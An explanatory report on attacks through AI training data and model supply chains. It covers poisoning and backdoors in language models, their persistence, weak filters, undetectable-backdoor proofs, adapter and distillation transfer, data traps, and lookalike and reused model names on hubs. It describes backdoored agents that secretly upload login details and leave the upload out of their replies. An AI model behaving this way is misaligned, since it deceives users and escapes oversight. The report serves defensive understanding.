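Clean post-training seems to remove a backdoor most reliably when it trains against the hidden behaviour. Zhang and colleagues planted four behaviours at a rate of 0.1%, then gave their models ordinary assistant and safety training. Three measurably survived: writing gibberish, repeating a private prompt, and favouring a chosen product or false claim. The fourth, obeying harmful requests after a trigger, did not. Safety training shows a model many harmful requests and rewards it for refusing, so it trains directly against obeying them, even though none of the examples contains the trigger. Developers have no particular reason to include examples that discourage gibberish after an unusual phrase.

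The gibberish backdoor still worked after post-training when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. That is about a million tokens, more than twice as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

Souly and colleagues ran a similar test on their language-switching backdoor. They fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. In Pythia, an openly documented research model, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut it to below 30%. The test favoured the defender, because the team knew which behaviour to train against.

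Training on unrelated clean data weakened backdoors more slowly. Continued pretraining eroded the language-switching backdoor, but how quickly depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned data. When they put all of it at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the attack's success rate fell nearly to zero after 100,000 clean examples.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes another backdoor that later training removed. Poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) created a backdoor that worked on more than 90% of triggered prompts. After clean DPO training on a harmlessness dataset, the model responded much the same with and without the trigger.

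Yet DPO barely affected the agents that Hu and colleagues trained. With the file-path trigger, the largest model's success rate in 32 tries was 92.0% after the worked examples, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% at the end of training. The DPO data covered harmful conversations, not suspicious commands. Training on worked examples made the backdoor easier to trigger. The average success rate had been only 30.2% after pretraining, when the model did not yet know the format of an agent's conversations. A laboratory that tested the model right after pretraining could have badly underestimated the problem.

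This explanation doesn't cover every result. Graf and colleagues removed most of the bias from their models by fine-tuning them on clean chat and safety examples, which presumably contained little about the companies involved. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the shift fell from 18.6 points to 7.4 in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. The larger models kept less of the poison's effect, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found.

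The two studies differ in too many ways to say which trend is more general. Graf and colleagues planted a preference without a trigger, used models of at most 1.3 billion weights, and compared the probabilities of two answers instead of counting harmful actions. A preference may also be easier to disturb by accident than a response to a trigger that never appears in clean data. Souly and colleagues mention earlier work in which deliberately trained backdoors survived safety training better in larger models, but those backdoors did not come from poisoned pretraining data.

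### Filtering before training

If a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, a filter has to catch nearly all of them. Suppose an attack needs 250 documents and a filter removes 90% of the poison. An attacker who plants 2,500 will still succeed, but one who can plant only 250 will be left with 25, well below the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Even an imperfect filter therefore increases the number of documents an attacker has to plant.

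Unusual text is the easiest to catch. Some laboratories have a language model rewrite web pages before training, and Graf and colleagues found that this removed planted gibberish and commands to repeat text. About two thirds of planted claims, such as that one company's products are better than another's, survived with their meaning intact, which is unsurprising because a good rewrite preserves what a page says.

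Poison that looks like normal training data is harder to find. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several filters on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 harmless ones from a set of mathematics problems. The filters that score how unusual a text is were set to flag the top 2%, which matched the true share of poison. A real defender would not know that share. Most of the configurations tested found none of the poisoned examples.

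Defences against poisoning may fail even when the defender knows the attack. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested six defences that work on the training data and concluded that poisoning can survive defences of this kind. In some tests, the defender had full knowledge of the method and target. One defence compared word frequencies in the poisoned dataset with those in a clean version of the same dataset.

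Results for captioned images are more encouraging. *TraceGuard* (2026) looks for groups of examples that share a suspicious pattern, on the principle that poisoned examples have to push a model in the same direction to have any effect. It decides how much to remove without knowing how much poison there is. It suppressed a variety of attacks across 19 test configurations. But it also removes some harmless examples from clean datasets, and an attacker who knows how it works may be able to adapt.

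### Whether access matters more than the number of documents

Anthropic argues that the 250-document result is less useful to attackers than it may seem, because their main difficulty has always been getting text into a training dataset, and the exact amount matters less. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

The argument is reasonable, but none of these studies compared one very long page with 250 separate ones. A dataset team might cut the page short or remove repeated passages. Souly and colleagues found that poison was less effective per example when many poisoned examples appeared in the same training step, possibly because learning the pattern takes a certain number of separate steps. A long page might have the same weakness if its pieces stayed together during training.

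An attacker without guaranteed access has to post the number of documents the attack needs divided by the chance that each one is included. By Graf and colleagues' estimate for planted comments, 2,500 documents would take roughly 65,000 posted comments, ten times as many as 250 would. Even that may be too low, because the comments in their test averaged only 37.5 words. At that length, 250 comments would hold fewer than 10,000 words, a tiny fraction of the text in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

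Souly and colleagues point out that laboratories often buy fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied this route less than attacks through the web. If a backdoor needs 100 poisoned examples, a contractor who writes a few hundred examples a week could produce them in a few days, without having to get them past a web crawler.

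## Hidden behaviour in published model weights

Someone who trains a model and publishes it does not have to get poisoned text past a crawler or a laboratory's filters. If they edit the weights directly, there is no poisoned data for anyone to find.

### Why good test scores do not rule out a backdoor

Ordinary tests provide some evidence of how a model behaves. Suppose the developer of the gardening app asks the model 300 questions, chosen at random from those customers send, and every answer is sound. If the model answered 1% of such questions badly, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the true rate is probably below 1%. But this applies only to questions like those in the sample, which would hardly ever contain a trigger such as "blue wheelbarrow".

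The developer could instead search for the trigger. At one test a second, trying every word in a vocabulary of 10,000 would take less than three hours. Trying every two-word phrase would take more than three years, and every three-word phrase more than 30,000. Faster computers would shorten the search, but an attacker can always add another word to the trigger. The trigger might also be a date or a topic. Even if a test set off the backdoor, the developer would still have to recognise the bad behaviour. Backdoor detection tools therefore have to look for other clues.

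### BadNets and the stop sign

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) is an early demonstration of the problem. The paper describes a user who downloads an image classifier, or pays someone else to train one, and accepts it if it does well on images the user kept back for testing.

BadNets first tested backdoors in networks that recognise handwritten digits. The trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which was always dark in normal images. The tests covered all 90 ways of making a network mistake one digit for another. On normal images, the backdoored networks' error rates were at most 0.17 percentage points higher than those of a network without a backdoor. When the pixel was present, the backdoored networks gave the digit the attacker had chosen at least 99.9% of the time.

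The team then attacked a system that finds American traffic signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They added pictures of stop signs with a sticker to the training data and labelled them as speed-limit signs. They tried three stickers (a yellow square, a bomb and a flower), each about the size of a Post-it note. The resulting networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. On ordinary signs, their average accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the altered pictures.

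Gu and colleagues also put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph is limited evidence, but it suggests that the trigger did not have to be a digital edit.

### An agent that conceals what it does

A backdoored agent can do the user's task properly while also doing something harmful, so the harm may not be visible in its answer, as a misread sign is. Pallakonda and colleagues trained agents to steal login details once the date reached 2026. They made two copies of each training conversation. In one, the date was before 2026 and the agent only did the user's task. In the other, the date was in 2026 and the agent also uploaded the user's login details. The agent's final reply was the same in both and never mentioned the upload.

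The team trained models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights and gave each 1,000 requests with the trigger and 1,000 without. Every poisoned model made the malicious upload on at least 99.6% of the triggered requests and at most 0.6% of the others. At the standard setting, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, none of the replies mentioned the upload. When the team showed the original model the same command and result, it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies, so the poisoned models had learned to leave it out. They learned this by copying replies that did not mention an upload, although nothing in the training explicitly rewarded silence.

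The poisoning was hard to detect from benchmark scores. Across 18 benchmarks, the larger poisoned models averaged between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the original model. The smaller ones were about 6 points below, but a user could easily blame such a drop on ordinary fine-tuning.

A date makes a convenient trigger because the attacker doesn't have to send the agent anything. Someone who tested the model in 2025 would have seen nothing wrong unless they changed the date. Pallakonda and colleagues add that users may review each command at first, but start approving them automatically after a run of good results. Those users would then rely on the agent's summary, which leaves out the upload. The experiment used only one harmful command and one kind of trigger, so it doesn't show that every hidden action would be as easy to train.

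### Laboratory models and models on hubs

Researchers made these agents, and the other backdoored models in this section, for experiments. The results show what a publisher could do, but not how many have done it. Matsuoka similarly calls BackReveal, another 2026 attack, "strong evidence of feasibility but not of prevalence". In that attack, agents looked up stored information about a user and sent it to an outside server. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time, but the experiment used invented user profiles and agents that could both read stored information and contact the attacker's server.

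Counting real backdoors in published models would be difficult. The warnings on hubs mostly concern code inside files, so the number of flagged models is a poor measure of how many have learned hidden behaviour. To confirm a backdoor, an investigator would have to find the trigger, reproduce the behaviour and show that someone had planted it. A lack of confirmed cases would therefore be only weak evidence that backdoors are rare.

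Even simple discrepancies can go unnoticed. In 2017, Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular source of image models, and found that the file for one of its 39 models did not match its published hash. The model had 49 stars and 24 comments, but none of the comments mentioned the mismatch. The team guessed that the author had updated the file and forgotten to change the hash, but an attacker's replacement might have gone unnoticed too.

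### What "undetectable" means

Better tests may not be enough to find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors would escape any practical test of certain kinds. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the decision on any application by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

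A backdoor is undetectable in this sense if no efficient program can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The proofs rely on the assumption, as does most of modern cryptography, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve.

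One of their constructions works for any classifier, but assumes that the tester can only submit inputs and see the answers. It uses a digital signature as the trigger. The company treats part of each loan application as a message and the minor details as a possible signature of that message. A component hidden in the model checks the signature with the public key. Ordinary applications don't contain a valid signature, so the model processes them normally. To reverse a decision, the company signs the message with its secret key and writes the signature into the minor details.

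A tester would have to forge a signature to find an application on which the backdoored and original models disagreed. Seeing applications that the company had already altered would not help the tester alter a new one. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checking component, so someone who examined the weights might notice it. They would then know that something was wrong, but still could not produce an input that triggered the backdoor.

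The other main construction is undetectable even to a tester who has all the weights and the training data, but it applies only to much simpler models. One type, which uses a method called random Fourier features, has a single hidden layer and makes its decision from the sign of a sum:

*w*₁ cos(2π(*g*₁·*x* + *b*₁)) + *w*₂ cos(2π(*g*₂·*x* + *b*₂)) + …

Here *x* is the input. The numbers *g* and *b* are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the weights *w*. The attacker replaces the random numbers with others that look random but share a secret pattern. Adding the secret key to the input then shifts the angle inside each cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. If the terms are 0.7, −0.2 and 0.4, their sum changes from 0.9 to about −0.9, and the decision flips.

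Recognising the pattern would be at least as hard as solving some problems that cryptographers rely on to protect data. Even if the bank obtained proof that the company had run the right training program on the right data, the backdoor would still be there, because the company had tampered only with the random numbers. However, anyone who sees an input before and after the change can find the key by subtracting one from the other.

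Neither result shows that backdoors in today's language models are undetectable. Language models have many layers, and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result for simple models a proof of concept, and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. The signature result is more general. If its assumptions hold, no practical test can find every backdoor in every classifier just by querying it. But it doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will stay hidden from someone who inspects the weights. An attacker who only trains a model on poisoned examples, as Pallakonda and colleagues did, gets neither result's guarantee and may leave traces.

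### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning might remove a backdoor by accident, even if the user can't find it. Gu and colleagues tested this by retraining their network for American signs to recognise five kinds of Swedish sign. They used a common method that retrains only the last few layers and keeps the earlier ones, which detect shapes. The table shows the average accuracy on Swedish signs.

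| Original network | Without sticker | With sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored and strengthened | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The sticker reduced the backdoored network's accuracy by 13.3 points and the clean network's by only 2.5. The backdoor survived because some neurons in the earlier layers responded only to the sticker, and the retraining did not change those layers. The team strengthened the backdoor by multiplying the weights leading into these neurons by 20 before the retraining. The sticker then lowered accuracy further, but accuracy on ordinary signs also fell, which a careful user might have noticed. In all these tests the sticker only made mistakes more common, whereas on the American stop signs it had produced one chosen answer.

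Users often retrain every layer, which makes a backdoor less likely to survive. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, studied this case with the language model BERT. They planted backdoors, fine-tuned all the weights on clean data, and checked whether rare strings such as "cf" could make the model call a negative film review positive, an abusive message harmless or a spam email genuine.

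The attack favoured changes to the weights that ordinary fine-tuning was unlikely to undo. It also gave the rare strings the same initial numerical representation as words the model already linked to the desired answer, such as "great" for film reviews. Fine-tuning barely changes the representation of a string that rarely appears in the data, so the link tends to last.

On film reviews, the trigger changed the answer in 100% of tests, even when the attackers could prepare using only a different set of reviews. Accuracy on reviews without the trigger was at least 92.2%, compared with 92.9% for a clean model. On abusive messages, the success rate was between 96.7% and 100%. Company names also worked as triggers for film reviews, so a company could in principle make a model that rates any text mentioning it as positive.

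The attack was much weaker against spam filters. When the attackers had the user's own dataset, the attack changed 57.8% of the answers. When they had to use a different dataset, the success rate was similar, but the filter became so much worse at its normal job that a user would probably have rejected it.

Kurita and colleagues also found that aggressive fine-tuning by the user weakened the backdoor but did not reliably remove it. With a learning rate two and a half times as high and smaller batches of examples, the backdoor's success rate on film reviews fell to between 50% and 63%. A clean model trained with the same settings lost 2 points of accuracy.

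### Add-on adapters and merged models

Many people share adapters, which are small files of adjustments to a base model. Most use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the file small by limiting the kinds of change it can make to the model's weights. Because users often combine adapters, an attacker can train one with a backdoor, merge it into someone else's useful adapter and publish the result.

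*LoRATK* (2024) tested a backdoor that inserted the attacker's content, using Llama 2 and a mathematics adapter. Adding the backdoor lowered the score on a mathematics test only from 30.2% to 29.9%. The backdoor's success rate was 90%, and still 80% after the team merged in a clean adapter for programming.

A later test in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests why the two functions interfere so little. The useful adapter changed only the model's attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another, and the backdoor changed only the feed-forward layers that follow them, so merging the two left both sets of changes intact. Accuracy on the useful task changed by about one percentage point or less, and someone who tested the merged adapter only on that task would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

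Merging whole models can weaken a backdoor because it mixes their corresponding weights. A simple merge sets each weight to (1 − *α*) times its value in model A plus *α* times its value in model B. If both came from the same base model, only B has a backdoor and *α* is 0.5, the merge halves each weight change that created the backdoor. *BadJudge* (2025), which studies backdoors in models that grade other models' answers, cites 2024 research that found that giving the backdoored model a share this small effectively diluted the backdoor. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) credits the same research with first showing that an attacker can contribute a model whose backdoor survives the merge. Both findings can hold because the result depends on how much of each model goes into the merge and on how the attacker prepared theirs, so dilution isn't a reliable defence for someone merging models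 from strangers.

### What students inherit from a backdoored teacher

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's answers, or from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token, without receiving the teacher's weights. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* found that existing backdoors in language models do not reliably pass to a student this way. A rare trigger seldom appears in the training prompts, so the student sees few examples of the hidden behaviour. The paper's own attack builds the trigger from common words instead. The full combination hardly ever appears in the training prompts, but the single words appear often and slightly shift the teacher's probabilities, which is enough for the student to learn the backdoor.

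Even when a backdoor passes from teacher to student, the student's version can differ from the teacher's. Sumit and colleagues trained teacher models to refuse any request containing the string "tq", then trained smaller student models on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained it. Qwen teachers that had learned the trigger at the end of a request also refused after 99% of other two-letter endings. Their students refused after "tq" 95% of the time, but after other endings only 44% of the time. Among Gemma models whose teachers had seen the trigger in random places, the students refused on the wrong strings more often than the teachers did (26% compared with 14%).

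The position in which the trigger worked could also change. It worked anywhere in a request to the Gemma teachers, but only at the end of a request to their students. A developer who found a backdoor in the teacher would therefore have to test the student separately, using more than the original trigger.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a teacher model can also pass a trait to a student through data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything besides numbers, then fine-tune a student on the rest. The student may then name the cat as its favourite animal, although it has never seen the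 instruction about cats.

The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model. One proposed explanation is that a model's weights link unrelated words and numbers, so making "cat" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. A student with the same base model has the same links, so training it to write those numbers also makes "cat" more likely. Other researchers have proposed different mechanisms, and the question is still open.

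Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect was an artefact of LoRA, because it was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected this by choosing the best learning rate separately for each rank. The effect was then strongest at rank 1 and declined steadily as the rank rose, so limiting how much the model could change made the hidden influence stronger. With 25,800 number sequences, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. Full fine-tuning could also pass on the preference, but it needed far more data.

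Nief and colleagues also found that the trait may appear only in the right context, and the correction doesn't affect this finding. They trained one student on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, with an opening instruction that identified the student as ChatGPT. When the test used the same instruction, 97.9% of the student's answers mentioned wolves. The figure was 13.0% without any instruction, not far above the original model's 8.9%, and 0.9% with an instruction that identified the student as Qwen. The opening instruction worked much like a trigger, though nobody had designed it as one. Feng and colleagues add that some students don't name the animal when asked for their favourite, yet still mention it in answers to everyday questions.

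Using a student from a different model family seems safer, but not completely safe. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that animal and plant preferences passed less strongly between families, but that the effect still grew with the amount of data. In another test, researchers gave Qwen teachers five false identities and removed every mention of those names from their answers. For each identity, a Gemma student trained on the answers came to rank that identity first. The student of the teacher given the GPT identity ranked GPT first after 100,000 examples.

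These traits are mostly harmless preferences, and the experiments don't show that a complicated instruction, such as one to steal login details, could pass through lists of numbers. But many public datasets now contain model-written text. If the garden-supply company fine-tunes its model on such a dataset, its model may pick up traits from the model that wrote the text, even though the hub's records would not list the latter as a parent.

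### Models that capture private training data

A publisher can also use a prepared model to obtain other people's data. Suppose the garden-supply company downloads a model, fine-tunes it on private messages from customers, and uploads the new weights but not the messages. Feng and Tramèr (*Privacy Backdoors*, 2024) showed that the original publisher might still be able to recover some of the training examples from the weights.

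They call the hidden mechanism a data trap. In its simplest form, it is a unit in the network that computes

*h* = max(0, *w*·*x* + *b*)

where *x* is the input as a list of numbers, *w* is a list of weights and *b* is one more adjustable number. Training changes *w* and *b* only when *w*·*x* + *b* is above zero, and the attacker sets them so that this happens for very few examples. When it does happen, *b* changes by some amount *c*, and each weight changes by *c* times the matching number in the input. The attacker knows the original values and can therefore recover the input by division. If *b* changed by −0.2 and two weights changed by −0.6 and −1.0, the input was 3 and 5.

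Later examples would normally overwrite this record. Feng and Tramèr therefore made the first change large enough to push *w*·*x* + *b* below zero for every later input. The unit then stays inactive, so the example remains in the weights until training ends. The method can fail if the model happens to classify the captured example correctly, but this is unlikely when there are many categories.

The team built more elaborate traps into two widely used models, one for images and one for text (BERT), and fine-tuned them on small public datasets. They recovered dozens of the fine-tuning examples, including recognisable grey versions of photographs and nearly perfect copies of questions such as "how is easter sunday's date determined?" The traps reduced the models' accuracy, but an attacker could offset this by starting with a larger model.

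The attacker needs the fine-tuned weights to read the training examples directly, and here the company would have published those weights. An attacker who can only query the finished model can still find out for certain whether a particular example was in the training data. Feng and Tramèr also reconstructed a training picture from a simple image network with fewer than 10,000 queries. They tested models that sort inputs into categories, with all the weights fine-tuned, and left adapters for later work. They reported only runs in which the traps had not ruined the model, so the attack is less dependable than its best results suggest.

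Some developers protect private data with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit what a model can reveal about any one example. They often choose weak settings because models usually leak much less than the theoretical maximum. Using a model prepared to leak data, Feng and Tramèr measured leakage close to that maximum, so weak settings may give little protection when the user doesn't trust the publisher.

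Another paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), describes a weaker attack that is easier to carry out and also works on language models that generate text. The attack helps an attacker learn which examples were in the fine-tuning data. The paper recommends that the makers of well-known models publish hashes so that users can recognise altered copies uploaded by others. Hashes would not help if the original publisher had planted the backdoor.

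## Impersonated publishers, reused names and unpinned versions

A user who trusts a publisher still has to check that a download comes from that publisher. Programs usually fetch a model by its address on the hub, such as "tomato-supplies/gardening-model". The part before the slash names an account, which may belong to a person or an organisation, and the part after it names a repository. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, people can manage only the repositories in their own account or in an organisation that lets them make changes.

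Whoever uploaded the files had access to the account named in the address. But the address doesn't show who registered that account, or whether it has the same owner as last year. Unless the program also specifies a version, the files it downloads from that address can change.

### Lookalike names

Anyone can register an available account name, even one that resembles a famous name. *Detecting Active and Stealthy Typosquatting Threats in Package Registries* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "facebook-llama/Llama-2-7b-chat-hf", which imitates the address of a chat model that Meta publishes under "meta-llama". Even a careful reader might miss the imitation, because the false name contains no spelling mistake and Meta used to be called Facebook.

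One repository in the facebook-llama account contained code that contacted an outside server when someone used the model, according to Protect AI's *Unveiling AI Supply Chain Attacks on Hugging Face*. The company also found accounts that impersonated Visa, SpaceX and other well-known firms, and several of these accounts hosted malicious code. A model supposedly from the retailer Alshaya would have sent the user's environment variables to the attacker, much as torchtriton did.

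The first large-scale measurement of lookalike names on the hub, from 2025, compared 1,020,755 models with the 100 most downloaded ones. It identified 1,574 potentially malicious lookalikes, of which 10.4% (about 160) had suspicious or harmful features. Among 127,011 organisation accounts, 302 had lookalike names, and 4.8% of those (about 14) showed clear malicious intent. These are small shares of the hub, but the comparison would have missed imitations of less popular models.

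A lookalike that is harmless today may also become harmful later. Jiang, Çakar and colleagues examined lookalike software packages known to contain malware and estimated when the attackers had added it. Most did so within a day of publishing the package, but about 14% of the packages were clean at first, so checking them on their first day would have found no malware. The dates are approximate because the registries had already deleted the packages.

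Registries can refuse names that are too close to popular ones, as the main JavaScript registry, npm, does. But many packages with similar names are harmless. An earlier detection tool flagged 640,482 packages that contained no malware. A strict rule would be especially awkward on a model hub, where someone who compresses a model often keeps its name so that people recognize it.

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes how AI models asked to fetch a repository sometimes invent the owner's name. An attacker could predict that name and register it.

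### PoisonGPT

In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin gave an early demonstration of a lookalike account on the hub, described in *PoisonGPT*. They altered GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI. They used ROME, a method that changes one factual association in a model's weights and leaves most others alone. The altered model named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon but otherwise answered normally. They uploaded it from an account called "EleuterAI", without the "h".

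The altered model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1%. But ToxiGen is about offensive language, so it was unlikely to reveal a false claim about the moon landing.

The model had just over 40 downloads before Hugging Face disabled it, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). Its page warned visitors that the account was not the real EleutherAI, though it didn't mention the false fact. Huynh told Vice that the people who downloaded the model probably knew it had been altered and wanted to study it. Huynh's company, Mithril Security, was advertising a product for tracing where models come from. The demonstration showed that someone could publish an edited model under a misleading name, but it didn't show that the name had fooled anyone.

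### The false Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, at the address "openai/privacy-filter". By 7 May, a repository called "Open-OSS/privacy-filter" was near the top of Hugging Face's list of trending models. OSS is a common abbreviation for open-source software, so users could easily mistake "Open-OSS" for an OpenAI account for open releases.

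The security company HiddenLayer discovered that the repository was malicious. Its report, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), explains that the attacker copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's own document about the model, so a cautious user who followed the link would have found a genuine document. The main difference in the copy was an instruction to download the whole repository and run a script.

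The script first printed fake training messages to look like an ordinary program for loading a model. It then ran a function, named as if it checked the files' integrity, that fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. The command started a chain of downloads ending with a program that stole saved passwords and login cookies from web browsers, searched for cryptocurrency wallets and took screenshots. The attack worked only on Windows. On Linux and macOS, the hidden command failed without showing an error.

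The repository reached first place on the trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer concluded that these numbers were "almost certainly artificially inflated". The evidence is strongest for the likes. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 504 had names made of a first name, a surname and three digits, and 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits. The other ten fitted neither pattern. HiddenLayer gave no similar breakdown of the downloads, but they averaged nearly four per second, which would be extraordinary for a new repository from an unknown account.

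Even if most of these downloads were fake, the high count put the repository at the top of a list that people browse for new models, where it could attract real users.

A download could harm someone only if a real person had made it, used Windows and run the script, and the malware then got past the computer's defences. HiddenLayer did not estimate how many people this happened to, and the number can't be worked out from the download count. It could be far below 244,000. Some news coverage still treated every download as a victim. TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* reported that the criminals had distributed the malware "to more than 240,000 computers".

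HiddenLayer reported the repository to Hugging Face, which removed it. The first version of HiddenLayer's report, on 7 May, described the repository as still trending, and an update early the next morning confirmed the removal. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had already run the script to wipe their computer and change every password stored on it.

The attacker had probably tried other names. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a nearly identical script, all uploaded by another account on 24 April. Their names referred to popular model families such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Some of the accounts that had liked the fake Privacy Filter also followed that uploader.

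Similar fakes have appeared since. In October, Antipov (2026) reported in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that people who wanted to run Qwen2 had instead run software that mined cryptocurrency for an attacker. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network. Victims of such a fake may find out sooner than people who download a backdoored model, because the software can't do what they wanted it for.

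### What a verified account proves

Organisations that verify their web domain get a badge on their Hugging Face pages. The badge helps against lookalike names, because whoever registered "Open-OSS" could not have proved control of OpenAI's domain.

Protect AI points out that people can easily overlook a missing verification badge, and that a program downloading a model by name can't check whether the account is verified. A missing badge is also weak evidence of fraud when few organisations have one, as was the case in 2022. If an attacker took over a verified account, the account would keep its badge.

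### Abandoned account names

A user can copy the correct name of a model and later get a stranger's model from it. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described this problem in 2025 and called it Model Namespace Reuse. After an organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the account name, create a repository with the old repository's name, and so take over the full address. The attack resembles buying an expired web domain that a dataset still links to.

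If the garden-supply company deletes its account, its model disappears and apps that try to download it get an error. The developers will probably notice and look for a replacement. But if a stranger registers the account name before a developer has switched models, the download starts working again with the stranger's files.

The takeover is harder to notice if the company has moved its models first. If a larger firm buys the company, transfers the gardening model to its own account and then deletes the old account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old address to the new one. Apps keep working, so developers have no reason to change their code. If a stranger then registers the old name and recreates the repository, the redirect stops and the apps download the stranger's model without an error.

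To move a repository between organisations, a user needs administrator rights in the first and at least write access in the second, according to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*. Someone who registered an abandoned name, however, needed no permission from its previous owner.

Unit 42 tested the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. Both still listed models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. For each service, the researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing code that would give them remote access to the computer running it. The code worked when they deployed the model through the service. They got into a container on Google's service, a closed-off environment with limited access to the rest of the system. On Microsoft's, they got the same permissions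 as the part of the service that ran the model. They removed the malicious code afterwards.

Google marked the models on its list with a green tick, which meant only that Google had confirmed they would run on its service. A customer could easily have mistaken the tick for a sign that a model was safe.

The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models at addresses a stranger could claim. These projects were at risk, but the only takeovers Unit 42 described were its own tests.

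After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began checking its list daily for models whose publishers no longer existed and blocking customers from deploying them. This should catch most abandoned names, though it might miss a name that someone re-registers within hours of its deletion. Unit 42 also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but warned that organisations that fetched models by name alone were still at risk.

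The more direct solution is to stop people from reusing names. GitHub, which also uses addresses made of an owner and a repository, does this for some projects. GitHub's *Username reference* explains that when an account changes its name, GitHub permanently retires the old address of any public repository that people copied more than 100 times in the previous week, so nobody can create a new repository there. The threshold leaves out projects that few people copied that week, including some that were once popular and that old programs may still refer to. Retiring names also doesn't prevent lookalikes, since an attacker can register "facebook-llama" without reusing "meta-llama".

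### Fixed and latest versions

Even if an account never changes hands, its files can change. Hugging Face repositories use Git, a system that keeps a record of every saved version. Each version, called a commit, has a long identifier that Git calculates from the files and their history. A developer can ask for the latest version of a model or for one particular commit:

```
from_pretrained("tomato-supplies/gardening-model")
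from_pretrained("tomato-supplies/gardening-model", revision="4e8c1f...")
```

The first line downloads the current version, as with an unpinned package, even if someone who stole the company's account uploaded it. The second line (with the identifier shortened here) keeps downloading the files from the commit the developer chose. If a stranger takes over an abandoned name, the new repository won't contain that commit, so the download fails instead of delivering the stranger's model.

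The revision setting also accepts labels such as "main" or "v1.0". The repository's owner can move these labels to a different commit, even though they look like fixed versions, so only the full identifier gives this protection.

Many developers don't pin model versions. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher et al., 2025) used an automatic tool to examine 200 open-source systems built on language models and found that 72 (36%) used at least one model name whose meaning the provider could change, such as "gpt-4o" instead of "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". Of 23 warnings checked by hand, 22 were correct. The 36% includes models that companies run on their own servers, where a stranger can't take over the name but the company can still change how the model behaves, so it doesn't estimate how many hub downloads are open to attack.

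Convenience is probably part of the reason developers leave versions unpinned. Hugging Face's documentation recommends fixing the commit, but Nguyen and colleagues note that nothing enforces this. They add that models have no equivalent of a lock file, which ties a software package's name to a verified hash. A commit identifier can serve much the same purpose, but developers have to add one by hand for every model they use.

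Pinning a version does not protect a developer who pins a malicious one. Someone who had pinned the commit of the fake Privacy Filter would have received the same malicious script every time. The script's behaviour could still have changed, because it fetched its command from another website. HiddenLayer notes that this let the attacker replace the malware without changing the repository.

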